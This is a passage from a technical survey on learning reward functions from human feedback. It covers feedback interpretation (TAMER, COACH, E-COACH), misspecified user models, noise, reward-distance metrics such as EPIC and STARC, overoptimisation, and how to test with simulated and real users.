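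| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Worked in a test, no proof |
| COACH | Can settle on a poor policy | Can settle on a poor policy | Converges |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

TAMER, from 2008, learns to predict the user's feedback on each action and always picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't plan ahead, because it assumes the user has already considered the consequences. This works with approval feedback, but with reward feedback every plain cell in the field earns 0. TAMER then avoids the mud, but nothing steers it toward the depot until the depot is one step away.

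E-COACH, the variant that Shah and colleagues propose, adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each piece of feedback f:

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f · Σ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The sum covers all the actions so far in the run, so each piece of feedback gives credit or blame to every action that could have led to it. On average, this changes the policy in the direction that increases the total discounted feedback. If the feedback is the reward, that total is the policy's value. If the feedback is the improvement, the later terms average zero under the current policy, so each action gets credit for its own advantage, which changes the policy in the same direction. COACH leaves out the factor γᵗ, so it behaves as if delays didn't matter. In a five-state example, going left earns 4 at first and 14 in total without discounting, while going right earns 10 at once. COACH would go left even when the discount factor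 is below 0.6 and going right is better.

These proofs assume that the user is consistent, and E-COACH may stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof for approval also assumes that approvals are added up over an endless run. If the run ends at the depot, the five correct moves of the dry route earn 4.1 at γ = 0.9. A robot that stops one cell short and then steps back and forth forever earns 6.5, because half of those steps are correct. A developer who treats approval as a reward therefore has to let the robot keep collecting approval after it reaches the goal.

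Shah and colleagues also ran three of the algorithms on a 10 × 10 grid, ten times each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three meanings of feedback, while TAMER did badly when feedback meant reward and had trouble when it meant improvement. They note that human trainers don't typically give one-step reward, so a program that reads a person's feedback as reward is probably misinterpreting it.

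### Wrong models of the user

Methods that infer a reward from behaviour also need a formula for how the user acts, and the formula is never exactly right. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming this formula did much more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of view. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one, whereas a program that models the person's short-sightedness infers nothing about the larger one.

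Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the formula can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a user whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed formula in every state, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance between the two sets of parameters is more than half the largest possible.

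The construction makes the user overrate exactly the actions that appear in the data. In one example, actions and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and a high parameter favours high actions. The user's true parameter is close to 0, but they greatly overrate actions in a tiny interval around 1. When action 1 appears in the data, the program infers a parameter near 1. Because the interval is tiny, the user's overall behaviour is almost indistinguishable from what the formula predicts. In practice, a user's bias is unlikely to match the data this precisely.

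Their positive result bounds the average squared error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* is the true one, and D is the average divergence between the user's real and assumed action probabilities in the states the user visits. Reducing D to a quarter halves the bound on the error itself. The bound requires a single best-fitting parameter vector, and both the real and the assumed behaviour must be strongly log-concave in the parameters, with constant c. Roughly, log-concavity means that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Ordinary tasks can break this rule. On one 3 × 3 grid, going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

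Hong and colleagues then simulated users who were short-sighted, underestimated the chance of slipping, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In every case, a more accurate user model gave a more accurate reward. These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little of the ambiguity that is usual in reward learning.

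Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and find that very mild errors in the user model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where it is 0 exactly when both rank all policies the same way. They don't use the distance between parameters because it depends on the reward's scale. They call a user model ε-robust to some real behaviour if every reward the program could infer from that behaviour lies within ε of the true one.

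A slightly wrong discount factor shows how. Suppose the user discounts by 0.8, but the program assumes 0.9 and will plan with 0.9. Adding 0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the user's reward is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change the user's behaviour. But

0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.1Φ(s′)

At a discount factor of 0.9, only the part in brackets is sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The rest adds a reward of −0.1Φ(s′) for reaching state s′, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Users who behave identically can therefore have rewards with opposite optimal policies at 0.9, and the program infers the same reward for all of them.

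The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their conditions differ. The discount example requires a reward that can take any value for any transition. With a few fixed features, the shaped rewards usually can't be written as w·φ(s), so the example no longer holds. A developer with a few weights is closer to the setting of Hong and colleagues, while one who trains a large reward network has more reason to worry about Skalse and Abate's result. Skalse and Abate are also concerned with recovering the user's preferences rather than imitating the user in the same task.

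A wrong formula is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate looked for the exact conditions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), they found that with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the right optimal policies only if the real user takes the best actions most often. The exact frequency doesn't matter. A user who picks the best move 40% of the time and each of three others 20% of the time would meet this condition, but the short-sighted walker would not.

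Schwarzer and colleagues collect behaviour from users who are pursuing known rewards, then train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without choosing a formula. The rewards must be known because a program generally can't infer both the reward and the user's way of acting from the same data, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018. The method's guarantee holds only if new users behave like those in the training data, so a network trained on simulated users also learns the simulation's mistakes.

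### Comparing kinds of feedback under noise

Metz and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that add comparable noise to several kinds of feedback: scores, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description, such as "moves like these are bad", is a score for a group of similar states and actions.

For most types of feedback, the program adds noise to the underlying reward before computing the answer, so a comparison flips only if the noise changes the order. For demonstrations, it adds noise to the states and actions instead. The noise level sets the standard deviation as a fraction of the reward's range, and Metz and colleagues cut off values outside that range. They estimate that this makes a given level about a quarter as severe as it would be with ordinary Gaussian noise, so a level of 0.4 here is equivalent to roughly 0.1 with ordinary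 Gaussian noise.

As the noise rose, rewards learned from scores and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from descriptions were more stable. Those learned from demonstrations changed little, but their correlation was already low. The trained agents were often surprisingly robust to noise, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly reverses the order of close pairs, so the network learns mainly from the clear ones. The swimming task was the most sensitive to noise.

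The results don't show that people should give descriptions. The simulated user described 10,000 groups of states and gave each group's average reward, which is almost the reward function itself, and a person would struggle to do this. The simulated noise also leaves out mistakes on easy questions, so the results probably overstate how well comparisons work. Each noise level was tested with only three seeds.

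Correlation between the learned reward and the true reward predicted performance poorly. On the humanoid task, agents came close to expert level with poorly correlated rewards, while on the four-legged task a highly correlated reward produced mediocre agents. Testing the effect of noise therefore requires training a policy and measuring its regret.

### A test protocol

The first run should use feedback with no errors, and its regret should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the fault is in the choice of traces, the features or the planner, and adding errors would only make it harder to find. Once regret does fall to about zero, the developer can introduce one error at a time.

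| Error | Suggested settings |
|---|---|
| Random reversals | e = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Trouble with close pairs | β chosen so that 5%, 15% and 30% of answers are wrong |
| Consistent reversals | The same 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs always wrong, selected by a feature or by similarity |
| Short-sightedness | γ = 0.9 and 0.7 within a clip |
| Different meaning | Reward, approval and improvement, for feedback on single moves |
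| Wrong user model | Assumed β at half and twice the true value, and a wrong discount factor |

Each setting needs at least two feedback budgets, one four times the other, because extra answers affect random and systematic errors differently. Once the effect of each error on its own is clear, the developer can combine the two most harmful ones. The final test should always use error-free answers.

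Ten seeds per setting, the number that Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used in their main experiments, are enough for a first pass but too few when some runs succeed and others fail completely. With a standard deviation of 42 points, as in RIME's hammering results, each method needs about 35 seeds for a 20-point difference between them to reach two standard errors. Using the same seeds for every setting helps because each comparison then involves the same hidden rewards and starting conditions.

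The learning curves usually narrow down the cause. To confirm it, the developer can switch off the suspected error and rerun the same seeds.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Regret falls slowly but keeps falling with more answers | Random reversals | Quadruple the budget |
| Regret levels off above zero at the same height for every budget | Consistent reversals or a wrong user model | Give the update rule the true error model |
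| Regret falls, then rises, while the fit to the user's answers keeps improving | The network is memorising wrong answers | Measure accuracy on new, error-free pairs |
| Performance drops as soon as feedback begins | A poor first reward is erasing what the agent learned by exploring | Train the reward network before feedback starts |
| Runs get longer while total feedback rises | The program is treating approval as reward | Watch for back-and-forth movement near the goal |
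| An old trace gets lower scores as the policy improves | The user is scoring improvement | Show the same trace every few rounds |
| Regret is low in training but high when the transitions change | The order is right but the strengths are wrong | Add e to the likelihood, and vary the assumed discount factor |

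## Testing the learned reward and moving to real users

The developer first uses simulation to measure how good the learned reward is, then finds out how much of that result holds with real users.

### Regret, ratios and weights

With a simulated user and a small MDP, the developer can compute the regret exactly. Many papers instead report the achieved value as a share of the best value, which makes tasks easier to compare. The direct route achieves 0.22 out of 0.59, or 37%, but this ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding a one-off reward of 1 at the start of every run would raise the ratio to 76% but leave the regret at 0.37. When the best value is negative, a worse policy gets a higher ratio.

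*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by dividing the regret by the gap in value between the best and worst policies. The worst policy in the field drives back and forth through mud forever and is worth −2.7, so the direct route's regret is 11% of the gap. That percentage looks small only because the worst policy is unrealistically bad, so a random policy makes a more informative second baseline.

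Three possible results for the field show that comparing the learned weights directly with the hidden ones is misleading. The hidden weights are −0.3 for mud and 1 for the depot.

| Learned weights | Distance from hidden weights | Cosine similarity | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| −0.6 and 2 | 1.04 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 and 1 | 2.70 | 0.58 | 0 |

Only the weights closest to the hidden ones lead the robot through the mud. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two weight vectors, so it correctly gives the second row a perfect score, but it still ranks the first row far above the third.

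*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* reports both cosine similarity, which it calls alignment, and the ratio of achieved to best value. Alignment doesn't depend on the scenario, but unless it is exactly 1, the developer can't use it to predict how the robot will behave. The ratio reflects the robot's behavior, but only in the scenarios tested. For example, suppose a severe flood stretches the dry route to 20 cells. The user would now rather cross the mud, but a robot with a mud weight of −3 would still take the dry route, with a regret of 0.11.

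### Comparing rewards without training a policy

In large problems, the developer has to train a policy before measuring regret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, because a good reward looks bad if training fails and a bad one can look good if the test environment hides its faults. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the program learns to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

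They propose a distance between reward functions, EPIC, that requires no policy. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards, such as those from a policy that mixes expert and random actions.
2. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average are states and actions drawn independently at random.
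3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the chosen transitions.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

Step 2 cancels the effect of shaping. If a potential Φ lowers the reward for every move out of s by Φ(s), it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The correlation in step 3 then removes differences in scale.

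For a reward that depends only on the current state, the formula reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. Suppose 20% of the transitions lead to mud, 10% to the depot and the rest to plain ground. Weights of −0.05 for mud and 1 for the depot then give a distance of 0.14 from the hidden reward, weights of −0.6 and 2 give zero, and weights of −3 and 1 give 0.40.

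EPIC therefore also rates the weights that send the robot through the mud as better, because it doesn't use the transition probabilities and so compares the rewards for any possible field rather than this one. Its guarantee is an upper bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't prove that the regret is high. The bound is also loose, because it contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 160 when γ = 0.9, and further factors for the size of the reward and the choice of transitions. Even if the further factors were 1, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would take a distance below about 0.0006.

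EPIC treats two rewards as identical if they differ by a constant. This is correct when runs last forever, but when runs can end, adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy, as the earlier bonus for every step did. To detect this, the developer has to add a final state with a reward of 0, where the robot stays after a run ends, and include it in the transitions.

Despite these limits, EPIC predicted performance well in a simulated maze. Gleave and colleagues trained rewards on answers from a program that knew the true reward, then trained new agents on each reward. They also tested the rewards in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

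| Reward learned from | EPIC distance | Return, first maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True reward) | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state rewards | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action rewards | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together. The policies trained this way did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did badly. A developer who plans to reuse a learned reward should therefore test it by training a new policy on it, not by evaluating the policy that was trained alongside it.

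### DARD and STARC

The independent draws in EPIC's second step can produce transitions that no robot could make, such as teleporting across a room. The reward was learned without feedback on such moves, so its values for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment. In two simulated environments, their distance, DARD, predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did. DARD requires a transition model, and the paper doesn't prove a bound on regret. One term of the formula can still involve impossible moves.

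STARC is a family of distances that removes one more harmless difference. If an action leads to either of two states at random, only the average reward of the outcomes affects the choice of action. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of some fixed policy, such as random actions, and the average is over the action's possible outcomes. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance that remains. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

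Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. The worst case covers every pair of policies, not just the optimal ones, so the distance between mud weights of −3 and −0.3 is nonzero even though they share an optimal route. With a weight of −3, wandering forever scores higher than taking the direct route, so a weak planner that found only those two policies would choose wandering and lose 0.22.

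They compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. DARD's advantage over EPIC was probably small here because the rewards were randomly generated rather than learned, so their values for impossible moves were no less reliable than the rest. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance cut its correlation to 0.052.

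| Distance | Differences it removes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, constants, shaping | A set of transitions | Uses moves that may be impossible |
| DARD | Scale, constants, shaping | A transition model | No proven bound on regret |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, outcomes that average out | Samples from the environment | Its guarantee covers one set of transition probabilities |

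All three are pseudometrics, which can assign a distance of zero to reward functions with different numbers, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. In large environments, though, a distance estimated from samples can be far from zero when the true distance is zero. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. The estimate was 1.38 for a randomly generated reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward, so the estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but the individual numbers meant little.

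For a small MDP, exact regret is easier to compute and more relevant than any of these distances. The distances are more useful when training is slow, or when the developer suspects that the training algorithm, not the reward, is causing the problem.

### Why a reward that predicts well can still fail

Another common test is to hold back some of the user's answers and check how often the learned reward predicts them. Skalse and colleagues object that this test covers only the kinds of traces in the test set. Optimising the reward changes the robot's behaviour, so the robot soon produces different traces.

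The planner also tends to choose routes that the learned reward overestimates. Suppose 20 routes are all worth 0.5, and the learned reward misjudges each by an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is 0.69 on average. With 1,000 routes, it is 0.82. A more thorough search therefore finds larger overestimates, even though the learned reward is no less accurate.

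A held-out test can easily miss a rare but serious error. If one trace in 1,000 passes through a cell that the learned reward greatly overvalues, about 0.2% of the comparisons involve that cell. The error then lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the trained robot might go to that cell on every run.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward like this, called Mirage, for their maze. It matches the true reward except near one distant point, which it makes more attractive than the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random behaviour, was only 0.02, lower than that of any learned reward. But agents trained on it had a return of −30.4, as bad as with the worst learned reward. The distance was even lower on transitions from an expert policy. It was large, at 0.40, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, because the expert's moves took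 the agent around the wall and the random moves took it off the usual path.

Researchers call this failure overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how performance under the true reward improves at first and then often declines, while the learned reward keeps rising. The best protection in testing is to include traces from the policy trained on the learned reward, since those are the most likely to contain behaviour that the reward overestimates.

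### How far fresh feedback helps

Each round of the loop can help correct overestimates in the learned reward, because it shows the user traces from the new policy that expose them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works over four rounds of training a language model. The simulated user, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

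After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made its true score collapse below zero. By the fourth round, the same amount of optimisation left the score positive. The gap between the learned and true rewards shrank in each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Fitting the reward to all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because it used four times as much data. A version fitted only to the newest comparisons isolates the effect of freshness, since its fourth reward had no more data than its first. This version still avoided the collapse, but it was run only four times, compared with eight for the other methods.

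Restarting each round's training from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had already exploited the reward often didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is less of a concern with an exact planner, which can start from old values and still find the best policy.

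*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., January 2026) introduced R2M, which updates the reward model after every training step and gives it access to the language model's internal activations. For each prompt, R2M takes the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest and uses them as a preference pair to update a small part of the reward model.

On held-out comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one language model and 78.6% with another. On a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. In a chat test, replacing the activations with random noise removed the benefit, so the activations seem to carry useful information.

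However, R2M collects no new feedback. Its preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if those scores consistently fail to reflect something users care about, the updates contain no user answers that could correct this. The results show that a reward model can be kept up to date with a changing policy using little extra computation, but they don't establish how many new answers a developer should collect.

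### Circular tests

A simulated test is circular if the learner assumes the same formula that generated the answers, and it will overstate the learner's accuracy. In the earlier example of reversed answers, the estimated mud weight was right only when the user's errors matched the learner's formula.

The simulations in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* have this problem because the learner assumes the same formula that generates the simulated user's feedback. The simulated user sets a slider between −1 and 1 in proportion to the difference in reward, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. In a pilot with three participants for the studies with people, a standard deviation of 0.35 fitted best. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.35 reduces how often a user lands within 0.2 of the intended position from 95% to 43%. The researchers suggest that such a high value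 may mean the formula is wrong. The slider kept its advantage in further simulations with noise of 0.3, but these changed only the amount of noise, not its form.

A developer can make the final test less circular in three ways:

- **Use a different simulator.** If the learner assumes logistic errors, the test user could make ridge errors, remember mostly the end of a trace, or overlook mud in tall grass. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the learner's code writes this simulator.
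- **Change the environment.** Moving a wall or stretching a route shows whether the reward is right or only produces the right behaviour in one place.
- **Hold out whole users.** If the same person's answers appear in both the training and test data, a program can do well by learning that person's habits. With simulated users, the developer should tune the method on one set of hidden rewards and test it on another.

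The matched and mismatched results are worth reporting side by side. If regret is 0.02 with the matched simulator and 0.15 with the mismatched one, most of the apparent success depended on knowing the user's error formula.

### Evidence from people

The slider is one of the few kinds of feedback that the same researchers tested both in simulation and with people. The simulation covered 284 runs of a driving task with ten features. After ten questions chosen by information gain, the learned behaviour achieved 98% of the best value with the slider and 95% when users could only choose A, B or "about equal".

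The participants then trained a robot arm to serve a drink. They answered ten questions per method, watched the resulting behaviour, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. The researchers also used log-likelihood to measure how well each reward predicted the participants' answers to ten new questions, with values closer to zero meaning better predictions.

| Participants | Choice of questions | Feedback | Log-likelihood | Rating |
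|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Random | Three options | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 | Information gain | Three options | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider clearly produced better predictions, as it had in simulation. But participants' ratings of the resulting behaviour favoured the three options in one study and the slider in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Participants also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease of use at 3.8 and 3.6 in the two studies, against 4.5 and 4.6 for the three options.

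This is consistent with the simulation, which also predicted only a small gain in behaviour. Ratings were already around 4, so the task was probably too easy to show a difference. The studies were also too small to detect a modest difference.

Human feedback can also change in ways that simple simulated users don't reproduce. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed feedback from 50 people who had watched agents learn three visual games and scored them continuously for five or ten minutes. People often gave very different scores to similar behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that evaluators' standards rise during training, so exploring earns praise early on but criticism once evaluators expect the agent to head for the goal. They show plots and examples but don't measure how often the scores were inconsistent. Some evaluators may also have been scoring improvement, in which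 case the changing scores were not mistakes.

Their method assumes that a person's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. It compares the ten clips in each five-second window, which gives 45 pairs, and treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then fits a reward to these comparisons.

For the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, this worked better than fitting the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Ji and Chen then had all 50 learned rewards vote on each pair and trained on the share of votes. Voting gave the best results with either group, and in two games it beat a dense reward written by experts. Pooling everyone's data did worse than voting in those two games.

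A simulated user with fixed standards and independent errors would not have revealed this problem. A developer can simulate rising standards by subtracting a running average of recent trace values from each score, so the same trace gets a lower score as the policy improves.

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated answers in their 2017 work on learning from comparisons. On simulated robot tasks, human answers ranged from about half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one walking task, human answers worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The built-in reward's bonus for staying upright was less helpful. Real users can therefore sometimes give the learner better guidance than the benchmark's reward, rather than just a noisier version of the simulated user's answers.

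Language models that stand in for users need the same comparison with people. Li and colleagues found error rates that varied widely between tasks, but they measured errors against a built-in reward, not against people's answers. A more relevant check is to have two people and the model answer the same 200 questions. If the model agrees with each person about as often as the two people agree with each other, it is a reasonable substitute for people on those questions. At 80% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3 percentage points.

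### First filter or false confidence

This evidence can be read as support for using simulation as a first test. Simulation takes few resources, and a method that can't learn a known reward from error-free answers usually has a fault that real users' feedback won't fix. In several cases, methods have also ranked the same with real users as in simulation. RIME and R4 each beat an earlier method with both simulated and real users, and the slider gave better predictions in both settings.

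The other reading is that simulation creates false confidence. The developer chooses the hidden reward, the features and the errors, and can test a method only on problems it was designed to solve. Real users shift their standards, make larger errors than the simulations assume, and care about things the hidden reward omits. For example, the humanoid policies earned high rewards but looked unnatural. The cases where rankings carried over to real users may also be a biased sample, since researchers have less reason to publish a method that works in simulation but fails with people.

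The evidence supports using simulation to discard methods and find bugs, but not to predict how many answers a person will need to give or how satisfied they will be. However, if the simulated user gives only bare comparisons, a developer might discard a method that would have worked with well-instructed people.

### The first study with people

A small pilot can replace some of the simulation's assumptions with measurements. The most useful addition is to repeat some questions later in the session. If a person reverses each answer independently with probability e, two answers to the same question agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 82% agreement suggests an error rate of 10%. The true rate may be higher, because people can repeat the same mistake. The developer can then rerun the simulation with the measured error rate and postpone the full study if the method fails in that simulation.

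In the full study, participants should compare the final behaviour with that of a simple baseline, without knowing which is which. Accuracy on held-out answers is a useful second measure, but in the slider studies it improved without a reliable gain in ratings. The study needs about 87 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 points, the size of the gaps in the slider studies. This assumes that the difference between each participant's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 14 participants, the average difference would have to be about 0.8 points for the same chance of detection.
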